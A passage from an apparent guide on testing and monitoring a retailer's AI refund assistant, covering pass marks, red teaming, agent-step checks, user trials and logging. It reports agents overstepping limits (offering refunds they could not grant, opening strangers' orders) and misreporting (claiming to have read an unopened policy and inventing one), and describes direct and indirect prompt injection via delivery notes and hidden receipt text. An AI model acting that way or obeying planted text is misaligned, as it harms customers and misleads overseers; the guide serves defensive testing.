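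According to IMDA, most people who use a government chatbot mean no harm and won't attempt sophisticated attacks. The tests should include some harder attacks for the few who will, but no application can resist every creative attack, so the pass mark has to allow for some failures. Even a single case of the worst failures, such as harmful specialised advice or answers that could mislead citizens, still requires investigation and a fix.

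In *Measuring What Matters*, an account of the pilot project behind Litmus, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) say they wanted only a rough idea of how well an application withstands simple, common attacks by an ordinary user. They leave each organisation to decide what is safe enough, and add that an application with a poor score may still be fit for release if something else, such as a login requirement, makes attacks less likely.

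These are good reasons for a pass mark below 100%, but they would support 90% or 98% equally well. A single overall mark can also hide a weakness in one category. If the four categories had equal numbers of prompts, an application could fail a fifth of the prompts on specialised advice, pass everything else and still score 95%. The single-failure rule catches this only if somebody reads the failures after seeing a passing score.

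The 5% is the share of attacks that produce an unsafe answer, not the share of users who get one. If one in a hundred of the retailer's conversations included such an attack, 5% would mean ten unsafe answers a month. An attacker who tries 14 different prompts, each with an independent 5% chance of working, is slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once.

A high safety score may also come from excessive caution. Goh and colleagues use refusals as a practical stand-in for safety and acknowledge that their scores don't measure usefulness. An assistant that refused to discuss anything would score 100%, but it would fail the retailer's separate pass mark for how often it turns away valid claims.

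The strength of the evidence also depends on how different the prompts are, not just how many there are. In its pilot, GovTech used a further 33,600 prompts that it made by applying attack templates to the basic 1,600. They help show whether disguising a request gets it past the safeguards, but they provide much less evidence than 33,600 independent tests would because they share the same 1,600 requests.

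A deployer could keep 95% as a starting pass mark for mild failures, such as an off-colour joke, but set a separate mark for each category. For failures that could injure someone, it could make passing the tests a strict condition of deployment.

### Changing a mark after testing

IMDA allows deployers to change a pass mark after seeing the results if they have evidence for the change and document it, but not to lower it just to get a pass.

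Sometimes a deployer needs a stricter pass mark after seeing the results. Suppose the assistant misstates the policy in three of 773 cases and passes, but all three customers wrote in Spanish. If a fifth of the cases are in Spanish, the assistant fails about 2% of them, and the retailer should add a separate pass mark for Spanish cases.

A deployer can justify lowering the pass mark if it has made the failure less harmful, but not because the launch date is approaching. Suppose the assistant fails the test with nine misstatements, and the retailer then decides to honour any return deadline the assistant gives. Customers who are given too late a deadline no longer lose their refunds, so the retailer can tolerate more errors of that kind. It can't tolerate more deadlines that are too early, because those customers may give up without sending anything back.

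The record should include the old and new pass marks, the test result, the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the launch. If the retailer fixes the assistant instead, it should retest with new cases, because the developers have now seen the old ones. It should also count its attempts. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 773-case test by luck, and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

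## Testing for attacks and for unauthorised actions

A fixed test set can't imitate an attacker who wants $100, because the attacker reads each refusal and tries something else. The retailer therefore has to attack its own assistant. It also has to check how the assistant uses its tools when nobody is attacking, because the assistant can still open the wrong record or make a payment on the wrong order.

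### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the retailer's instructions, the policy passages, the order record and the customer's message as one long text. Suppliers train models to prioritise the deployer's instructions, but prompt injection can still make a model follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types a malicious message into the chat. IMDA separates such a message into a goal, such as getting a stranger's address, and a technique, such as role play or a false claim of authority. The goals depend on the application, so the retailer has to write its own. The techniques change quickly but apply to many applications, so the retailer can take them from public collections and pair them with its goals.

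In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in a web page, an email or a receipt, and the user may not know it is there. A filter that screens only typed messages will miss the attack, so an application that resists direct injection can still be vulnerable to indirect injection.

Attacks and unauthorised actions can both lead to leaked data or misused tools, but so can ordinary mistakes. A retailer's assistant might give out a customer's address because an attacker tricked it, or because two customers have the same name. The retailer should test for this leak with and without an attacker.

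### What an outsider can reach

To decide which attacks to try, the retailer lists everything the model reads and who can write it. Only staff can edit the policy documents. Outsiders control three other inputs:

- the chat messages
- uploaded receipts, including any text too faint for a person to notice
- parts of the order record, such as the name and delivery note that the customer typed at checkout

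The order record is easy to overlook because it comes from the retailer's own database. Each of these inputs could influence any of the assistant's four actions:

| Action | What an attacker could gain | What ordinary software can enforce | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer | A written promise of a refund the policy rules out | Very little | Ask the assistant to confirm an invented exception |
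| Look up an order | Someone else's name and address | Return only the signed-in customer's orders | Request an order that belongs to a second test account |
| Pay up to $100 | A refund that is not owed | Check the deadline, the owner and earlier refunds | Claim on an order that is past the deadline |
| Ask an employee to approve more | Approval based on false facts | Show the employee the original order and receipt | See whether hidden text changes the assistant's summary |

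Three inputs and four actions make twelve routes from an input to an action, and the retailer should test each one. To test the route from the order record to the payment tool, a tester places an order from a test account, puts an instruction in the delivery note, and later asks an ordinary question about the parcel. IMDA recommends testing for indirect injection in general this way, by planting text, then using the application normally and checking whether it treats the text as information or as an instruction. The tester should also run the same case without the planted text. If the assistant pays out both times, it has misread the policy and the planted text made no difference.

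To detect leaks, IMDA suggests planting made-up markers, called canary phrases, in the data the application can read. The retailer could add an invented customer whose address appears nowhere else, then search every reply for that address. IMDA also suggests counting the times an application agrees to reveal something but fails. An assistant that offers a stranger's address and gets it wrong hasn't leaked anything, but after a change to the order lookup, the same behaviour could reveal the real address.

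### Permission checks and the CyberCX figures

Ordinary software can close some of the twelve routes completely. If the lookup tool returns only the signed-in customer's orders, no input to the model can make it return another customer's, and a few conventional software tests can confirm this. If the model decides who may see an order, the retailer has to test that decision against every attack technique it can find, and test again when new ones appear.

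Many companies seem to have left such decisions to the model. According to the website Shadow AI Watch's summary of the 2026 Hack Report by the security company CyberCX, testers could change what some models treated as the user's identity and access rights. The models also had more power over other systems than their tasks required.

CyberCX (2026) reports that half of its penetration tests of AI applications last year found at least one severe weakness, meaning one that could have let an attacker in. It says this is almost double the rate for web applications, which Shadow AI Watch gives as 26%.

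CyberCX sells these tests, so it benefits from alarming figures. Its sample also includes only organisations that pay for security testing. Shadow AI Watch says organisations that don't test are probably less secure, but the sample could instead overstate the problem if customers mostly order tests of applications that already worry them. And a severe finding in an AI application can be an ordinary security fault, such as weak authentication between the model and its tools. The retailer can't estimate its own risk from these figures, but they do suggest that an AI application needs security testing at least as thorough as a website's, including tests for ordinary faults.

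### Planning a red-team exercise

IMDA distinguishes targeted red teaming, which tests for harms chosen in advance, from open-ended red teaming, which looks for failures nobody has thought of. The retailer could spend most of its time testing the four hard gates from its risk table and one afternoon on open-ended red teaming.

Who takes part affects what the exercise finds. Security testers know the techniques, while the refunds team knows which stories dishonest customers tell. The retailer also needs a Spanish speaker. In one test that IMDA describes, a manufacturer's internal chatbot protected confidential information when asked in English but not when asked in Chinese. Role play was the most effective attack.

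For at least part of the exercise, testers also need to know how the application works. According to AI Verify Foundation, the British testing firm Advai refined its attacks on an AI agent in the Global AI Assurance Pilot by studying how the agent passed work from one step to the next. An outsider would normally lack that information but could discover some of it by trial and error. The retailer could have its testers work as ordinary customers on the first day, then give them the instructions and a diagram of the application on the second.

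The retailer should decide in advance how much testing to do, for example three people for two days plus 500 automated attempts on each hard gate. In automated red teaming, another model writes an attack, scores the response and revises the attack. This is easy to repeat, but a person still has to check the attacks that the model scores as successful. For refunds, the payment log is better evidence of a successful attack than a model's score.

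For each attempt, the testers record:

- the exact message or file, and the goal
- the version of the model, instructions, documents and tools
- the replies, tool calls and final result
- the number of attempts and the time it took to get there
- how often the attack worked when they repeated it

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts it counts. Suppose a tester fails 60 times to get an unjustified refund, then finds a doctored receipt that works in nine of ten attempts, including the first. The tester could report a success rate of 1.6% by stopping at the first success, 13% by counting all 70 attempts, or 90% by counting only the attempts with that receipt. A colleague who sends 1,000 prompts copied from a public list and succeeds with two would report 0.2%.

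The retailer learns much more from the full description, which is that a skilled person needed two days and 61 attempts to find an attack that now works about nine times in ten, for up to $100 each time. The retailer should fix this vulnerability before worrying about the difference between 0.2% and 13%.

### CheckMate and Changi Airport

One of two examples from the pilot is CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages. Its agent can search the web, visit pages and scan links before it drafts a verdict. The volunteers worried that scammers would slightly alter a message so that the agent declared it genuine, or send something that brought the service down.

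AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) describes Advai's tests:

| Source of prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| PINT, a public set of prompt injections | 300 |
| BIPIA, a public set of indirect prompt injections | 100 |
| Advai's own ready-made prompts | 50 |
| Written by hand for CheckMate | 386 |
| Generated by models from the handwritten ones | 380, sent as 1,112 queries |

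Advai tested text, images and captioned images separately and gave each test an identifier that recorded the type of input, the goal, the run and the repeat. The work took 115 hours for human evaluation, 16 for building the semi-automated tests and six for connecting the systems.

The public prompt sets gave a useful first look but were a poor guide to CheckMate's overall robustness, probably because PINT is meant for testing filters that detect injections and because neither set contains the sort of scam that people forward on WhatsApp. A deployer with little money could run the public prompts in an afternoon and keep its staff's time for the handwritten ones.

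AI Verify Foundation reports that CheckMate resisted a variety of attacks, and credits its design more than the choice of model. The service reviews inputs and outputs separately, limits what users can send, answers one message at a time, and involves people. But there are no published success rates, and the pilot's organisers did not ask for any, so outsiders can't judge how well CheckMate resisted the attacks.

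The retailer can copy only some of this design. Its customers need conversations of several messages, which give an attacker more chances. CheckMate also has an advantage over the retailer because a doctored scam message has to fool the agent and then the person who reads it. No employee will look at a doctored receipt for a $40 kettle, so it only has to fool the retailer's assistant.

The testing firm PRISM Eval ran a much larger test on Changi Airport's chatbot, which answers travellers' questions. It sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts to a copy of the live system, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025). Its software revised the prompts based on the chatbot's replies, and a model graded each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information). A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

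PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get a harmful reply, which at least takes the attacker's effort into account. The airport had to decide how many steps were enough, because there is no accepted standard for public chatbots. PRISM Eval also compared the results with its ranking of bare models, but the comparison has limited value because a chatbot with filters and documents is so different from a bare model.

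All 27,000 prompts were attempts to make the chatbot produce harmful text. A test like this would cover only the first row of the retailer's table of actions. The retailer would probably learn more from a few dozen attempts to misuse the payment tool than from another 27,000 prompts about violence.

### Checking for wrongful refusals

A chatbot can pass an attack test by refusing too many requests. At Changi Airport, a second firm, Guardrails AI, ran about 100 simulated conversations on each topic and checked whether the chatbot refused questions it had the information to answer. The firm adjusted its automated graders over three or four rounds until their grading matched the criteria agreed with the airport, and people then reviewed a sample from every topic.

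Deployers have to be careful about which refusal rate they use. AI Verify Foundation describes Changi's measure as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. IMDA suggests measuring the share of legitimate requests that the application refuses. Suppose the retailer's assistant refuses five of 1,000 legitimate requests and 45 of 50 attacks. The rate is 10% by Changi's measure, because five of the 50 refusals were wrong, but 0.5% by IMDA's.

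The second number is the better pass mark for the retailer because it doesn't change with the number of attackers. The first helps judge a filter. If most of the messages the filter blocks are innocent, the retailer should adjust it. Either way, the tests need harmless inputs that resemble attacks, such as a genuine receipt printed with "please disregard our previous invoice".

### Why the result is not enough for an agent

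An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out a series of steps with tools. The refund assistant is a simple one. Suppose a tester asks it four times for a $40 refund on a broken kettle:

| Run | Steps | Final state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the order and the policy, then pays | $40 paid | Pass |
| 2 | Opens six other customers' orders before finding the right one | $40 paid | Fail |
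| 3 | Policy search breaks, so it guesses the rule | $40 paid | Fail |
| 4 | Checks everything, pays, gets no confirmation and pays again | $80 paid | Fail |

A tester who checked only the final state would pass runs 2 and 3, while one who checked only whether each step was permitted might pass run 4, since paying $40 for this kettle is allowed.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to require an exact sequence of steps only when the agent follows a fixed procedure. Otherwise, they would fail an agent that reached the right result in a different way. The retailer can require the assistant to check the order before it pays, but it doesn't matter whether the assistant reads the receipt or the policy first.

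The strongest evidence for checking the steps comes from a joint exercise by the Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes, reported in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The agents did routine work, such as handling refund requests and preparing for new employees. They had access to sensitive data, and no one attacked them. Each institute ran three unnamed models ten times on 11 scenarios, for 660 runs across both institutes. People wrote yes-or-no criteria for completing each task correctly and for handling the data safely, and a model graded the runs.

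| Institute and model | Fully correct runs | Fully safe runs | Both | Safety checks never triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, A | 59% | 57% | 39% | 5% |
| Singapore, B | 39% | 36% | 14% | 12% |
| Singapore, C | 8% | 14% | 2% | 26% |
| South Korea, A | 34% | 35% | 8% | 16% |
| South Korea, B | 12% | 13% | 3% | 18% |
| South Korea, C | 0% | 3% | 0% | 82% |

In Singapore's tests, Model A completed the task correctly in 64 runs, but 21 of those runs were not fully safe. In South Korea's tests, 28 of its 37 correct runs were not fully safe. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the task would have missed the safety problems in all 49 runs.

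The last column covers checks that the agent never got far enough to fail. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't put a password in it. The institutes left these checks out of the safety scores. If South Korea had counted them as passes, Model C would have looked like the safest of the three models, meeting about 93% of its safety conditions against 83% for Model A, even though it completed nothing correctly. The retailer should likewise report how many of its tests reached the point where something could go wrong.

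Some of the unsafe runs may be false alarms. People who checked a tenth of the runs disagreed with 18% of the grader's safety verdicts on them. One common reason was that the grader treated reading sensitive information as a violation even when the agent had not disclosed it. But the full report on the exercise, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), later listed retrieving more data than a task needs as a risk in itself. A deployer needs to decide in writing whether opening six strangers' orders is a failure, so that all its graders apply the same rule.

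The two institutes also got very different results from the same models and tasks. Their software for running the agents and simulating users differed, and Model A's share of fully correct and safe runs was 39% in one set-up and 8% in the other. The models are probably out of date, but a deployer still shouldn't expect another organisation's result for an agent to hold in its own set-up.

Individual failures from the exercise make good tests for the retailer. One agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy, claimed to have read it, and followed a policy it had invented. Another was supposed to give delivery updates but offered refunds it had no power to provide. The retailer can make the policy search fail, or delay the confirmation of a payment, and see whether the assistant stops, asks for help or makes something up. Baek and colleagues had their grader inspect the tool calls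 as well as the replies, since an agent can email a password to someone without mentioning it in the chat.

### Testing agents in groups

Some deployers use several agents that share work. The retailer might one day have one agent read receipts, another decide on claims and a third make payments. Testing each one separately would not be enough, because each agent acts on what the others report. If the receipt reader reports that it checked a receipt it never opened, the payment agent can follow its own instructions and still pay a refund the customer isn't owed.

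A deployer should therefore test the whole group of agents with its real channels of communication, and include runs in which one agent misbehaves. In those runs, the deployer should look at whether the other agents notice, carry on regardless, or start skipping their own checks.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

All these tests are meant to make an application do something harmful, so testers must make sure that no real harm results. In the exercise by Singapore and South Korea, Baek and colleagues ran most of the tools as local copies with no internet access, to reduce the risk of an agent doing something irreversible. Using copies also let them change the records and dates to suit each scenario.

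A refund assistant under test could pay real money or email real customers. To prevent this, the test copy needs passwords that don't work on the live systems, as well as the copied order database and the dummy payment tool. Its only internet connection should be to the supplier's model. A set-up mistake could still leave another connection open, so before the first attack and after any change to the set-up, someone should try to reach the live payment system and an outside website from inside the test copy, and confirm that both attempts fail.

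Isolating a test is harder when it also has to be realistic. In earlier tests, the Singapore institute and its partners had seen agents assume that a scenario was artificial when it contained addresses like bob@example.com. For the exercise with South Korea, the institutes therefore used realistic names and email addresses. The messaging service Slack was difficult to copy, so they connected the agents to a real workspace, where actual users could see anything the agents posted.

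A realistic email address may belong to a real person, so if the retailer uses such addresses, its test email tool should record messages without sending them. If one service has to stay real, as Slack did, the retailer can give the test a separate account that contains only the testers.

### Reading a clean result

Suppose the retailer's three testers work for two days and never get a refund they aren't owed. The retailer now knows that these people, with this much time and information, could not get such a refund from this version of the assistant. Unlike the results for policy questions, the number of failed attempts can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, because the attempts aren't a random sample of what attackers will try.

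The retailer should also check in the logs that the text of each attack reached the model. If the software that reads receipts drops faint text, the model never received the hidden instructions, and its resistance to them remains untested. The assistant is safe from that attack for now, but better receipt-reading software could expose it.

The deployer can also test how well the red team finds vulnerabilities. A developer could make a second copy of the assistant, switch off the check that an order belongs to the customer, and give the copy to the red team without telling them about the change. If the testers miss such a serious vulnerability, their failure to find others is little evidence that the assistant is secure.

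A clean result after two days of testing is more reassuring about opportunists, who will give up much sooner, than about organised thieves. Two days of skilled work is a lot for one $100 refund, but a trick that works on 500 accounts brings in up to $50,000. A daily limit on the assistant's total payouts would contain that loss, even if the thieves use an attack that the testers didn't think of.

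## Testing with the people who will use the system

Most customers aren't trying to attack the retailer's assistant, but they still behave differently from the customers in its test cases. A customer whose second kettle has failed might type "its broken again" and forget the order number. When the assistant asks for a receipt, one customer finds it, another doesn't believe it is necessary and phones the company, and a third gives up. A scripted test that grades only the assistant's reply would give all three conversations the same score.

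### How users change a model's results

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how well models answer questions alone with how well people answer them with a model's help. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, each answered every question 50 times on their own. In the main study, 650 paid participants answered some questions unaided and others by chatting with a randomly assigned model. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

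On maths, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. The difference between the models also shrank, with GPT-4o's average lead falling from 25 percentage points when the models worked alone to 9 when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they first tried the question themselves. A retailer that chose its model by benchmark score could pay for a difference its customers would hardly notice.

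People introduced ambiguity, while the model working alone always received the full question and all the answer options. But people also caught some of the model's mistakes, and the smaller model made more mistakes. As a result, a model's accuracy on a question was a poor predictor of its users' accuracy on that question. The correlation was about 0.45; it would have been at least 0.88 if users had done as well as the model.

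There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to refunds. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, while a customer knows things that nobody has written down, such as how the kettle broke. Customers also have more than ten cents at stake. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar gap. On many benchmarks, novices with a model scored below the model alone, though they beat novices without one.

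People's satisfaction with an answer is also a poor guide to what they do with it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred an AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. So a retailer can't tell from a satisfaction survey whether customers followed the assistant's instructions.

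### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to measure ordinary use directly. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST designed three scenarios as harmless stand-ins for more serious risks:

| Scenario | The application's task | Risk it stands in for | Scripted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
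| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Leaks of privileged information | 3 |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that suit a person's diet | Worse service for some groups | 8 |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using real places and times | Confident false statements | 5 |

Each application went through three levels of testing. In the first level, testers ran the scripted prompts. In *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) kept this level small because they assumed developers had already tested their models extensively. In the second, red teamers tried to make the application misbehave, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

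The third level, field testing, was the closest to ordinary use. Testers asked about their own favourite series, diets and travel plans, and chatted for as long as they liked. They then filled in a questionnaire about whether the answers were helpful and accurate, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. A short test can measure only what people intend to do, but a retailer can also check what customers did, such as whether they returned a product.

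Trained annotators then read the conversations. One of their questions was whether the application had violated a guardrail, either by revealing something it should have withheld or by withholding something it was allowed to share. NIST (2025) gives these counts:

| Was there a guardrail violation? | Before calibration | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
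| Question did not arise | 223 | – |
| Total judgements | 964 | 267 |

These are judgements, not conversations. The pilot covered 508 dialogues, and some received more than one judgement.

Annotators were undecided in 111 (15%) of the 741 cases in which they reached the question, so the violation rate could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 111 was a violation, to 40%, if all of them were. Violations of some guardrails are hard to judge from a transcript alone. To recognise a spoiler, for example, an annotator has to know what happens later in the series. The retailer's annotators will need the order record and the policy, and the retailer should report how many cases they still couldn't decide.

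Calibrating annotators (as opposed to a model grader) is meant to make their standards consistent. They typically judge the same material, compare verdicts and agree on how to apply the criteria. *NIST's ARIA Annotation* places this step after the annotators' training and first judgements, and before a quality check. Annotators found a violation in 29% of their yes-or-no verdicts before calibration and 18% in the calibrated set. The calibrated set is much smaller and may contain a different mix of conversations, so the drop doesn't prove that the annotators had been too strict.

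### How ARIA's risk score works

ARIA combines annotators' judgements and testers' questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index, a score from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. ARIA converts every answer to the same 0–10 scale and summarises the answers to each question. It then averages across the questions, separately for annotators and testers, but uses the median for field testers. The average of those two results is the score for that level of testing. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so good results at one level can't offset bad results at another.

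NIST published scores for three applications:

| | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Application B looked worse as testing got closer to real life, while application C looked better. A deployer that ran only scripted tests would have been too optimistic about B and too pessimistic about C.

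But neither pattern is well established. C's 6.30 comes from a few scripted prompts. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the prompts may not have resembled real use, that the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that users may have missed problems the annotators saw.

The order of B's scores depends partly on the choice of average. Its score for ordinary use combines 3.58 from annotators with 5.00 from testers. The testers' results on five questions were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00, which have a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the score for ordinary use would have been 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming score.

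The testers' score for whether the application had revealed spoilers was 0.00, meaning they reported essentially none. Annotators gave the same application a score of 3.26 for guardrail violations in field tests. Part of the difference may come from permitted information that the application withheld, but viewers also can't always recognise a spoiler for an episode they haven't seen. Similarly, a customer who hears the wrong return deadline may give the assistant full marks. The retailer should therefore check the answers against the policy as well as asking customers what they thought.

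Deployers can't use the scores to rank the applications, because each application had a different task. The scores also have no margins of error, and the exercise had only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The procedure is more useful to a deployer than the scores. On September 18, 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A small retailer could start with a simpler version, using the same task and the same annotators at all three levels.

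### Simulated users

Field tests are slow, so many developers have a second model play the customer. It can hold a thousand conversations overnight for little more than the cost of running the models. By comparison, base pay alone for the participants in *ChatBench*'s main study came to $3,250.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely user simulators resemble people. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators talked to the same agent, using 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, at rates of up to 77.8%.

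The simulators were too easy to serve. They were polite, gave their details up front and seldom complained when something went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Neither using a more capable model nor asking for more realistic behaviour reliably fixed this. In a small trial, instructions based on the study's findings made one simulator less like people overall.

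The study also found that automatic grading often disagreed with people's judgments. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches the expected result. People rated as successful 71% of the conversations that failed this check, and they rated a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may be due to errors in the benchmark, and a customer can't see the database. For the refund assistant, it makes sense to record both the payment and the customer's view of the outcome.

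*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators could also make an agent look worse than it was. The agent succeeded with 31% of real people in the US on retail tasks that it never completed for a simulated customer. It succeeded with 39% of real people on tasks that it completed 60% of the time in simulation. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the overall success rate from 67% to 76%.

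Simulation also hid differences between groups of customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group. The study used an old agent, GPT-4o, and was entirely in English, so the retailer can't assume its own agent has the same gaps or rule out a larger one for its Spanish-speaking customers.

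The causes of failure differed too. In a sample of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent was the main cause of 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. In the conversations with people, the more common cause was that the person had misunderstood something or followed the task only partly. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would fix the agent's mistakes but not learn that its questions were confusing.

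*UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that simulators may also leak information, invent facts or end the conversation early, any of which can spoil a test. Someone should read a few dozen transcripts to check for these problems before trusting the results.

Simulated customers are still useful for comparing versions of the assistant and finding obvious faults before real customers encounter them. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. The retailer can't learn from simulated customers whether a real customer will believe the assistant's answer or what that customer will do next.

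### A staged trial for the refund assistant

The retailer can begin with its own staff. If 30 employees each hold ten six-minute conversations with the test copy, that produces 300 conversations in 30 hours of staff time. Each employee gets a situation, such as "your kettle arrived broken and you have lost the receipt", and puts it in their own words rather than following a script.

After each conversation, the retailer asks the testers what they understood, whether they believed it and what they would do next, because even a correct reply can leave someone with the wrong deadline in mind. Employees who know the policy will use its vocabulary, so the test group should include warehouse staff, new recruits and a few paid outsiders, some of them elderly or Spanish-speaking.

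The employees who approve larger refunds are users too. The retailer can mix 20 invalid requests into 200 and count how many of the invalid ones the employees approve. If they approve most of them, the $100 limit gives the retailer very little protection.

In the next stage, the retailer connects a random 5% of customers to the assistant for a month. This produces about 1,000 conversations, or 33 a day, which is few enough for staff to read every one. Everyone else gets the existing service and forms the comparison group. The retailer should assign groups by customer rather than by conversation, so that someone who comes back stays in the same group. A holiday or a faulty batch of kettles could account for any difference between this month and last month, so a random comparison group is more reliable than a month-to-month comparison, though the latter would be easier.

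Before the trial starts, the retailer writes down when it will stop:

- **Hard gates:** one confirmed case, such as a leaked address, switches the assistant off and sends its customers to staff.
- **Policy errors:** the sixth misstatement of the refund policy pauses the trial.
- **Payouts:** the assistant stops issuing refunds for the day once it has paid out $1,000.

The limit of six is a compromise. Over 1,000 conversations, an assistant that misstates the policy 0.2% of the time would have less than a 2% chance of reaching it, while one that misstates the policy 1% of the time would have about a 93% chance. If a quarter of the conversations lead to refunds averaging $40, payouts will be about $330 a day, so the $1,000 limit should rarely affect honest customers.

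To compare the trial with existing service, the retailer could count customers who contact it again about the same order within two weeks. If 10% do so now, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%, but less than a 20% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. The retailer should make this comparison only once, at the end, because if it checks every day and stops at the first apparent difference, that difference will often be due to chance.

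Counting repeat contacts also misses customers who gave up, so someone should phone a sample of customers from both groups. Some harm takes time to appear, such as when the warehouse rejects a late return, so the retailer should follow the trial's orders for several weeks before expanding.

Consent is simple for employees and paid testers, who can agree in advance and should be free to decline. Customers should know that they are talking to an AI and that staff will read the conversation. They also need an easy way to reach a person without losing their place in the queue. When the retailer compares results, it must still count customers who ask for a person as part of the assistant's group. Otherwise, the retailer would be judging the assistant only on the customers who were willing to use it.

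Staff who spot a wrong answer should correct it that day, even though this makes the trial look safer than an unsupervised launch would be. Recording each error before correcting it preserves evidence of the failure.

If the month goes well, the retailer can raise the share to 25%. That means 5,000 conversations a month, too many for staff to read in full, so this stage also tests whether they can catch problems by reading a sample.

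## Monitoring after release and retesting after changes

Once every customer can use the retailer's refund assistant, it holds 20,000 conversations a month, and staff can read perhaps 400 of them. The retailer therefore needs good records and a way to choose which conversations staff read.

### What to log

A customer complains on November 20 that the assistant gave her 14 days to report a broken kettle, when the policy allows 30. The retailer can find the cause only if it saved the right details at the time:

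| Record | What the retailer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Text and version of each retrieved passage | Whether the search returned an old policy or the model misread the current one |
| Version of the instructions and filters | Whether somebody had just changed them |
| Model identifier and effort level | Whether the set-up matched the one the retailer tested |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and result | Whether the assistant looked up the right order |
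| The reply before and after filtering | Whether a filter removed something important |
| The assistant's recommendation, what the employee saw, and the employee's decision | Whether a person caught the mistake, missed it or introduced it |

Recording only the name of the policy page isn't enough, because someone may have edited the page since. Records of human overrides are the easiest to lose, because employees make those decisions in the approval queue, not in the chat software. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists logs scattered across systems as a common obstacle. A small deployer can solve much of this problem by giving each conversation one number and using it in the chat, payment and approval systems.

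The retailer should limit how much of this it keeps and who can see it, because the logs contain addresses, photographs and sometimes an account of an injury. But restricting access can slow investigations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in 2025 that took weeks to diagnose, partly because privacy controls kept engineers from examining conversations that users hadn't reported.

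The retailer could keep the full text for a few months, accessible only to a handful of reviewers, and keep the version numbers and tool results for longer with personal details removed. Thirty days would be too short for the full text because a dispute over a rejected return can start later than that. If the software that removes personal details replaces every address with "[address]", a reviewer can't see that the assistant gave one customer another's address. Labels such as "customer 1" and "customer 2" would let the reviewer see the error.

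### Signals and what they miss

| Signal | Failures it misses |
|---|---|
| Random review | Rare failures, and harm that appears only later |
| Complaints | Wrong answers that customers believed, and customers who gave up |
| Employee overrides | Anything the assistant does without approval, and mistakes that employees approve |
| Automated flags | Failures nobody wrote a rule for, and errors the grading model shares with the assistant |
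| Reversed transactions | Valid claims the assistant turned away, because there is no payment to reverse |

Overrides may fall because the assistant is making fewer mistakes or because employees have stopped reading the requests. The retailer can find out which by occasionally adding invalid requests to the queue, as it did in its trial.

Surveys are a weak substitute for complaints. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Complaints are also hard to interpret at first. Users began reporting worse answers to Anthropic in early August 2025, but the company couldn't distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback until late August. The retailer should at least divide the number of complaints by the number of conversations, since both will rise in December.

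### What 400 conversations can show

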